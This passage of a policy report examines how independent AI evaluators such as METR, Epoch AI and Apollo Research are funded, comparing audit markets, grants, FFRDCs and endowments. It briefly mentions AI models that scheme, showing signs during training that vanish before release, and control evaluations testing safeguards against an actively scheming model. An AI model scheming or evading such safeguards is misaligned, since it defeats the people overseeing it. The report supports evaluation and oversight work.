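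AVERI took no payment for the pilot and refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, though it accepts free model use from several of the developers. It endorsed the bill that became the Illinois law but could not sell the required audits to developers without changing its policy, and neither could METR. The evaluators with the strictest rules on money may therefore stay out of a market in which developers pay auditors directly. Brundage has suggested that developers could pay without selecting the auditor, much as in a pool that assigns evaluators centrally.

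### Work that a compliance market would neglect

If the law required audits, developers would pay for whatever helps them meet their legal duty, including reviews of safety documents, checks on internal controls and cybersecurity, and tests for the dangers named in the law, such as help with biological weapons. Much of this work is valuable, and philanthropists could stop subsidising it.

However, no developer needs METR's time-horizon chart to pass an audit. The chart is useful because it compares many companies' models over several years, while an audit covers one company and is largely confidential. An independent verification organisation (IVO) that worked for three developers might know which had the weakest safeguards but be unable to tell anyone except the government. Epoch AI's public data on computing and benchmarks would be equally hard to sell to developers as a way to comply with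 the law.

Open-ended research is hard to sell because a contract can't specify its result in advance. Apollo Research, for example, wants outsiders to examine how models change during training, when signs of scheming may appear and then vanish before release. According to MINT Research, Apollo doubts that developers would buy this as help with debugging. Developers already look for the failures their own engineers are best placed to find, and they have the least reason to examine those that need an outsider. A law could require such assessments, but someone would first have to pay to develop them.

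The legal definitions in Illinois and the federal bill cover only catastrophes, so audit fees would not fund research on AI's effects on employment, discrimination or public debate. The audits also would not cover developers below the thresholds.

A compliance market would fund some new testing methods. Applicants for a federal IVO licence would have to explain how their tests will keep up with the technology, and could lose the licence if their methods became obsolete. But an IVO that built a better test would have a commercial reason to keep it secret from competitors, and California lets IVOs redact trade secrets from the yearly reports in which they describe their methods. Several IVOs might each pay to build similar tests that academics and small evaluators couldn't use.

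Compliance work could also draw staff away from public research. If five developers each had a permanent IVO team of six and a yearly audit as large as Apollo's pilot, this would take about 40 researchers, nearly as many people as METR employs. Most would come from the same small group of specialists that public research relies on, and auditors could offer them higher salaries and recover the money through the fees they charge developers. Donors who wanted to keep the public measurements going would have to match those salaries.

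## Paying for evaluation as a permanent service

Many people read METR's time-horizon chart and Epoch AI's data on computing, but hardly anyone buys them, so somebody has to keep paying for them after each grant runs out. Funders could commit money for years ahead, as governments do for weather forecasts and employment statistics. This could give evaluators the stability they lack, but it could also prolong support for a weak evaluator or an obsolete test.

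### Four features of standing funding

Standing funding combines a multi-year commitment, money for maintenance, a duty to publish on schedule, and a review before renewal. This combination distinguishes it from a large long-term grant.

With a multi-year funding commitment, an evaluator knows today what it can spend in its third year. Maintenance money that managers can't divert to new projects pays for replacing old tasks, updating software and keeping servers secure. A duty to publish means the evaluator must release results on dates it has announced in advance, even when a finding is awkward for a funder or a developer. A review determines whether the service should continue, early enough for staff to find other money or other jobs if it shouldn't.

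The features work badly on their own. A long commitment without a review would fund an evaluator regardless of the quality of its work, and an evaluator that had a publication schedule but no maintenance money would end up publishing inaccurate figures.

Evaluators' current funding has some of these features. The budget of the UK's AI Security Institute runs to 2030, but no law obliges the institute to publish anything. Coefficient Giving has supported Epoch for more than four years through a series of grants, none of which guaranteed another. METR has money for several years, but it warns that it may measure a new model late or not at all.

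### What a gap between grants destroys

An evaluator that replaces its test suite has to run the old and new versions on the same models. Suppose model A has a time horizon of 10 hours on the old suite and 12 hours on the new one. If model B then scores 24 hours on the new suite, horizons have doubled between the two models. Without A's score on the new suite, readers could only compare B's 24 hours with A's 10 and would conclude that horizons had grown 2.4 times. An evaluator that runs out of money during the changeover may never get another chance to test both suites on the same models, because developers withdraw old models.

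Even a short interruption in funding can leave a permanent gap in the data. Charles Keeling's record of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, began in 1958 and is one of the most important data series in climate science. It has no readings for February to April 1964, when budget cuts interrupted the work.

Secure systems also need constant attention. Even between evaluations, someone has to install security updates on the servers that hold unpublished test problems, cancel the access of people who leave and check for intrusions. If an evaluator stops this work for months, a developer might reasonably want a new security review before sharing another unreleased model.

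Losing staff is probably the most expensive result of a funding gap. Suppose a three-month gap leads ten researchers to leave, and hiring and training each replacement takes nine months. The evaluator loses 7.5 researcher-years of work. At the $600,000 per researcher per year assumed earlier, keeping all ten through the gap would have cost $1.5 million.

A gap can also leave nobody available to investigate an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, or to test a powerful open model that a company releases without warning.

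The risk of a funding gap makes evaluators plan less far ahead, even if the gap never comes. In December 2024, Apollo Research planned to start work on control evaluations in about the second quarter of 2025. These evaluations test whether safeguards hold against a model that is actively scheming. Apollo had nine months of funding and a six-month minimum reserve, so it could safely spend only three months' money, which would run out shortly before the new work was due to start.

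### Five ways to commit money for years

A renewable core grant is the simplest instrument. A donor agrees to support an evaluator's general work for a fixed term, pays in instalments, and reviews the work before the term ends. The timing of the review matters because an evaluator in the last months of a five-year grant is as insecure as any other. If the donor instead gives three years' money and adds another year after each annual review, the evaluator always has at least two years' notice of a withdrawal. The donor also commits less at any one time. If the evaluator spends $20 million a year, the donor would owe at most $60 million instead of $100 million.

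Legislatures can make a similar promise through a multi-year appropriation, which either lets an agency spend money over several years or approves the money before the year it is needed. A later vote can still cancel the funding. For decades the US Congress approved money for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead, partly to shield it from political pressure. In July 2025 Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already approved for the next two fiscal years, and the Corporation announced within weeks that it would close.

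US agencies use cooperative agreements to fund an outside body while taking a substantial part in its work. An agency typically approves a plan for several years and releases the money a year at a time, depending on progress and congressional funding. Such an agreement would let CAISI's staff design tests with a nonprofit, which could hire people at its own pay rates. But officials who share in the work can also steer it, and the arrangement offers little protection from a hostile government. In December 2025 the White House budget director announced a plan to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research, which has operated since 1960 and is run by a consortium of universities under a cooperative agreement.

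That research centre is also a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). An endowment differs from all of these because the donor gives a large sum once and the evaluator pays for its work from the investment returns.

| Instrument | Usual commitment | Who can end it | Review before renewal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable core grant | Two to five years | The donor | If the donor wants one | Dependence on one donor |
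| Multi-year appropriation | As long as the law states | The legislature | Through the budget process | A later vote can cancel it |
| Cooperative agreement | Several years, with money released yearly | The agency or the legislature | Yearly progress checks | Officials share control of the work |
| FFRDC | Up to five years at a time | The sponsoring agency | Compulsory | The sponsor may order less work than planned |
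| Endowment | No end date | Normally no one | None unless the donor requires it | A very large sum produces a small income |

None of the five includes a duty to publish on schedule. A funder would have to write that into the agreement.

### RAND's federal centres

Among well-known AI evaluators, only RAND already depends on long-term government agreements, though they don't fund its AI evaluations. It runs four federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), three for the Department of Defense and one for the Department of Homeland Security. The oldest, Project AIR FORCE, dates from 1946.

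The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's rules for buying goods and services, requires each federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) to have a written agreement with its sponsor (*35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements*). The sponsor has to define the centre's mission, whether it may work for anyone else, who gets its assets if it closes, and what happens to any money left over. The agreement can run for at most five years, as can each renewal.

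An AI evaluator would need a particularly clear rule on who owns its assets. The most valuable are unpublished test problems, records of how long people took to solve them, and years of results. If the evaluator owns them, a funder that wants to replace it has to start again without them.

An FFRDC may not compete with ordinary organisations for federal work, except for the job of running an FFRDC. The restriction makes sense because the centre sees confidential information and knows its sponsor's plans. But the Federal Acquisition Regulation does not require the ban to cover the centre's parent organisation. According to RAND's *About NSRD*, the division that runs one of the defence centres also works for the State Department, allied countries' defence organisations and philanthropic foundations. For an AI evaluator, this exception could undermine the rule, because one part of the organisation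 could learn a developer's secrets while another sold advice to that developer's competitors.

Before renewing its agreement with a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), the sponsoring agency must carry out the review described in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017-4 Reviewing FFRDC's*. The agency considers whether it still needs the work and whether someone else could do it, and assesses the centre's costs, objectivity, independence, speed of response and knowledge of its field. These criteria would also suit a review of an AI evaluator. However, the head of the sponsoring agency makes the decision, and an agency that has come to rely on a centre has a reason to judge it leniently.

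A new FFRDC for AI might be hard to set up. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's rewritten *FAR Part 35* (2025) has a section on limiting the creation of new centres. Adding AI evaluation to an existing centre could be easier. Since 2014, NIST, which houses CAISI, has sponsored a cybersecurity FFRDC run by the nonprofit MITRE.

An FFRDC agreement gives an organisation more assurance of a long relationship than of money. GovConWire reported on a $417 million contract for one of RAND's defence centres under which the Pentagon committed no funds at signing. The total was a ceiling, and RAND had to wait for orders. RAND's *Uniform Guidance Supplementary Financial Report* (2026) lists about $54.5 million in spending on the US Air Force orders that followed, in the year to September 2025. One order accounted for $31.7 million, and nearly 50 smaller ones made up the rest. RAND can plan around the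 large order but has to keep finding smaller ones.

Project AIR FORCE's own budget line has been steady. HigherGov's *RAND Project Air Force* puts it at $33.0 million in fiscal 2014 and $38.4 million in 2024, and the largest fall in any one year was 5 per cent. Epoch's general grants have varied far more. But inflation can slowly shrink even secure funding without anyone deciding to cut it. US consumer prices rose by about a third over the same decade, so the Air Force's money bought roughly 12 per cent less research in 2024 than in 2014.

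### How RAND combines federal work with donations

RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* give its income for the year to September 2025.

| Source of RAND's income | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and grants | $426.2 million | 77% |
| Contributions | $96.7 million | 17% |
| Investment income and gains | $30.1 million | 5% |
| Other | $2.7 million | 0.5% |
| **Total** | **$555.7 million** | **100%** |

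Federal agencies provided 92 per cent of the US income in the first row. If all of that row came from the United States, the federal total would be $392 million, or 71 per cent of RAND's income. The true share is lower because RAND also has clients abroad.

RAND's contributions nearly tripled from $32.7 million the year before, but part of the money will arrive later because RAND counts an unconditional promise as income when the donor makes it. One donor owed about 68 per cent of the promised money still outstanding in September 2025. RAND has more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, according to its *How We're Funded*, but it can still depend heavily on one person or foundation for money it is free to direct.

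RAND uses donations and its endowment for research that is too new or too urgent for its usual clients, because federal sponsors mostly pay for answers to their own questions. Project Canary fits this description and is funded by donors, even though RAND had been selling research to the government for nearly 80 years when it announced the project. A federal centre for AI evaluation would probably also need donors, especially for work on risks that its sponsor did not yet take seriously.

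### Statistical agencies and scientific databases

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics provides a service much like the one evaluators might offer. It repeats the same measurements every month, revises its methods, and publishes on dates announced well in advance. Congress approves its budget of roughly $700 million each year.

The Bureau is permanent in law, but its money arrives a year at a time, and in 2025 this interrupted its work. A dispute over the federal budget shut much of the government from 1 October to 12 November. The Bureau could not interview households for October's unemployment rate or collect most of that month's consumer prices, and it cannot properly collect that data afterwards. The unemployment series, which had run every month since 1948, now has a gap.

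The Bureau's permanent mandate did not protect its leadership either. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed its commissioner hours after a weak jobs report, although she had been appointed to a four-year term. But because the Bureau had a publication schedule, people could tell when figures were missing. CAISI had no such schedule, so when the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in 2026, there was no due date to show that a report was missing.

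The UK's Office for National Statistics had permanent staff and public funding, but it let one of its main surveys, the Labour Force Survey, deteriorate. By 2023 only about 17 per cent of the households it approached were responding, and that October it suspended employment estimates based on the survey. Robert Devereux, a former senior civil servant who reviewed the Office in 2025, found that its interest in new methods and products had distracted it from its core statistics. Evaluators face the same temptation, since a new benchmark attracts more attention than repairs to an old one. A maintenance budget that managers can't divert would help.

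Scientific databases are a precedent closer in size. The Protein Data Bank, a free archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins, opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 1971 with seven structures. The US part of the archive relies on fixed-term awards from federal science agencies, which gave it $34.5 million for five years in 2019, or $6.9 million a year. Its funders have kept renewing their support for over half a century without ever promising to make it permanent. Google DeepMind later used the archive to train AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, a use nobody could have foreseen in 1971.

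The Arabidopsis Information Resource collects genetic data on a small plant that biologists use as a model for others. The National Science Foundation funded it from 1999 but phased out the money by 2013. Its staff formed a nonprofit and began charging universities and companies for subscriptions. The database survived, but people who don't subscribe now wait a year for new data. A year's delay would make evaluation results for frontier AI models nearly worthless to the public, although it is tolerable for plant genes.

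### What an endowment would cost

An endowment that pays out 4 per cent a year needs $500 million to fund $20 million of work a year, enough for 33 researchers at $600,000 each. At that rate, METR's $71 million would fund $2.8 million of work a year, or fewer than five researchers.

Even this modest payout lasts only if costs barely rise. If the fund earns a return of r and pays out a share p at the start of each year, both the fund and the payout grow at

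(1 + r) × (1 − p) − 1

An endowment that earns 5 per cent and pays out 4 per cent grows by 0.8 per cent a year (1.05 × 0.96 − 1). Ordinary inflation would slowly erode the purchasing power of the evaluator's budget, and rising pay for AI researchers would erode it much faster.

If costs start at C and grow at a rate of g, the fund needed to cover n years is

F = C × (qⁿ − 1) / (q − 1), where q = (1 + g) / (1 + r)

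When g equals r, the answer is C × n. For costs that start at $20 million and grow by 25 per cent a year, q is 1.25/1.05, or about 1.19, and ten years require about $495 million. An endowment of $500 million, which would last for ever if costs stayed at $20 million a year, would have less than $8 million left at the start of the eleventh year to meet a bill of $186 million. The table gives other cases, all with a 5 per cent return.

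| Yearly growth in costs | Cost in the tenth year | Fund needed for ten years | Full years that $500 million lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20 million | $162 million | No limit |
| 5% | $31 million | $200 million | 25 |
| 10% | $47 million | $249 million | 16 |
| 25% | $149 million | $495 million | 10 |
| 50% | $769 million | $1.6 billion | 6 |

Spending growth of 25 per cent a year is plausible in this field. METR's 2024 spending and the earlier estimate of $21 million for its staff in 2026 imply growth of about 60 per cent a year. But most of that would come from hiring, and an evaluator can choose to hire more slowly.

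A donor with $500 million could instead spend it all over ten years. With the same 5 per cent return, that would provide about $62 million a year, three times what the endowment would. The endowment would still exist in 2036, but by then the world might need very different tests, or different organisations to run them.

A reserve of 12 to 18 months' spending would give evaluators most of the protection they need, because it would cover almost any gap between grants. For an evaluator that spends $20 million a year, the reserve would be $20 million to $30 million, or 4 to 6 per cent of what the endowment would cost.

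Established research institutes use their investments in roughly this way. RAND's long-term fund was worth $355 million in September 2025, but the $15.3 million it paid out that year would have covered only ten days of RAND's spending. Resources for the Future (RFF), an environmental research institute in Washington, is a smaller example. RFF's *Financial Reporting* gives a 2026 budget of $16.25 million and a reserve of $56.2 million. The reserve could cover the whole budget for over three years, but if RFF treated it as an endowment and paid out 4 per cent a year, the payout would cover 14 per cent of the budget.

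### Epoch AI's shares

Epoch AI holds AI and semiconductor shares in its reserve as a hedge against the costs of an AI boom, but it does not disclose how much it holds or in which companies.

Suppose Epoch held $3 million in such shares. If their value doubled in a boom while Epoch's yearly costs rose by $2 million, the gain would cover the increase for 18 months. The shares would be useful protection against high costs but not against the loss of donations, and they might make that problem worse. The foundation behind Epoch's main donor owns Anthropic shares, so a crash in AI shares could shrink Epoch's reserve and its donations together.

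At that size, Epoch's financial interest in its own findings would be small. If one of its reports moved the price of the shares by 1 per cent, Epoch would gain or lose $30,000. But the conflict would grow with the fund. An endowment of $500 million with a tenth in AI shares would gain or lose $500,000 from the same report.

A small conflict of interest can be expensive even if it doesn't change an evaluation's result. In 2006 the Institute for Defense Analyses, which runs FFRDCs, reviewed a plan to buy F-22 fighter aircraft while its president sat on the board of a company that made parts for them. The Pentagon's inspector general found that he had not influenced the result. But the controversy tainted the review, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and Congress demanded another from a different FFRDC, so the government had to pay for the work twice. The second review, by RAND, was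 even more favourable. It estimated that the plan would save about $411 million, compared with the Air Force's own figure of $225 million.

Epoch could keep most of its hedge and reduce the conflict of interest by using an outside manager, banning trades around the time it publishes, and disclosing how much it holds. Excluding frontier developers and their main suppliers from its holdings would reduce the conflict further. A funder could then replace the hedge by linking Epoch's grant to an index of AI researchers' pay. The funder would bear the risk that a boom raises pay, which it can usually do more easily than Epoch.

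### Would permanent money protect outdated tests?

Standing funding could keep people working on a test long after it stopped being informative, because the staff who built the test know it best and their jobs may depend on it. This objection is serious because a leading benchmark can become too easy within 14 months.

A funder can partly avoid paying for outdated tests by funding a measurement, such as how long AI agents can work unaided, without tying the money to any one test. Each test could then have an expiry date. For example, a test might be dropped from the main results after 18 months, or sooner if it has fewer than 25 tasks that the best model fails more than half the time. With 25 independent tasks, the margin of error is already about 20 percentage points either way. The evaluator could keep running an expired test on smaller and openly available models, where it might still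 show differences.

Replacing a test when it expires risks a break in the series of results. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to build the next test before the old one expires and pay to run both for a time. This is another reason to fund maintenance in advance, since an evaluator that applies for a grant only after its test has failed will not have a replacement ready in time.

### Entrenched evaluators and weak accountability

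A long commitment also favours the organisation that gets it first. Over the years, that organisation gains experience, confidential data and contacts inside the developers, which make it increasingly hard to replace. For example, RAND has run Project AIR FORCE since 1946, and a rival would find it very hard to match the knowledge RAND has gained.

Competitive renewal can work, though. Defense Daily's *RAND Wins $495 Million DHS Support Contract* reports that in 2016 the Department of Homeland Security replaced an FFRDC run by another nonprofit, ANSER, with a new one run by RAND. The department chose RAND again in a later competition, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Sticks With RAND To Lead Homeland Security FFRDC*. In 1998 the Protein Data Bank's funders chose a group led by Rutgers University over Brookhaven, which had run the archive for 27 years, and the new team took over the data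 without closing it to users.

Both examples involved something a new team could take over. A fair competition for AI evaluation would require the incumbent to hand over its tasks, software and past results, and developers to give the winner the same access the incumbent had. The old and new teams would also need to overlap for a time. For an evaluator that receives $20 million a year, paying both teams for three months would add $5 million to a five-year agreement worth $100 million.

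Small organisations can't compete for the main contract without money, so a funder could set aside 15 per cent of the budget for challengers. On a $20 million budget, this would pay for five researchers to repeat some of the incumbent's measurements and try different methods. The incumbent should have no say in choosing the challengers. Even if no challenger ever won the main contract, they could find mistakes that the incumbent had missed.

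Guaranteed income could make it easier for an evaluator to ignore complaints. But an evaluator that depends on one grant after another is accountable mainly to its donors, who may care more about new projects than about correcting old data. Standing funding could make an evaluator accountable to more people if outside experts helped review its work and the funder published the results. The reviewers could check whether the evaluator published on time, whether others could reproduce its figures, and how it handled its errors.

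The length of the term is harder to get right. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would be more than 30,000 times as long after five years. Nobody can write a sensible list of tests for such a period, but researchers commonly stay in a job that long. A funder could therefore commit to the organisation for five years and let outside experts revise its programme every year. These reviews would change the tests but not the total budget, except in cases of misconduct or repeated failure to publish.

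### Which work suits standing funding

Standing funding suits work if stopping the work would destroy something a later grant could not restore. A project grant is better for work that may fail, has a natural end, or needs to be independent of the main evaluator.

| Work | Better form of funding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public measurements of new models | Standing | Their value depends on an unbroken series |
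| Replacing tasks and human comparisons | Standing | The need returns with every generation of models |
| Secure systems and stored results | Standing | Someone has to look after them all the time |
| Incident investigators | Standing | Nobody can apply for money before an incident |
| A pilot for a new benchmark | Project | It may fail, and it ends with a clear product |
| A new way to detect scheming | Project, over several years | The result is uncertain, and rival teams may do better |
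| An outside review of an evaluator's methods | Project | The reviewers should not depend on the evaluator |
| Assessments inside a developer | Both | The team needs permanence, but each assessment has its own scope |

An illustrative budget for the standing work comes to about $20 million a year. Twelve people to measure models and maintain the data would cost $7.2 million, and six incident investigators would cost $3.6 million. Renewing tests in five areas at the faster rate estimated earlier would cost $820,000 per area, or $4.1 million. Running 20 models at up to $180,000 each adds $3.6 million. That leaves $1.5 million for challengers, half the share suggested above. The total is probably somewhat high, because the $600,000 allowed for each employee already includes some computing and expert time.

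Some work that begins with project funding will come to need permanent funding. A benchmark may start as a pilot and become something that governments and investors consult every month. Epoch's public tracker of data centres, for example, has a project grant but will start to lose value as soon as Epoch stops updating it. A funder that pays to build such a tracker could decide at the outset what would justify keeping it, such as regular use by several governments, and set aside a year's running costs. Epoch could then keep the tracker up to date while looking for the next grant, or archive the data and close it if it failed the funder's test.
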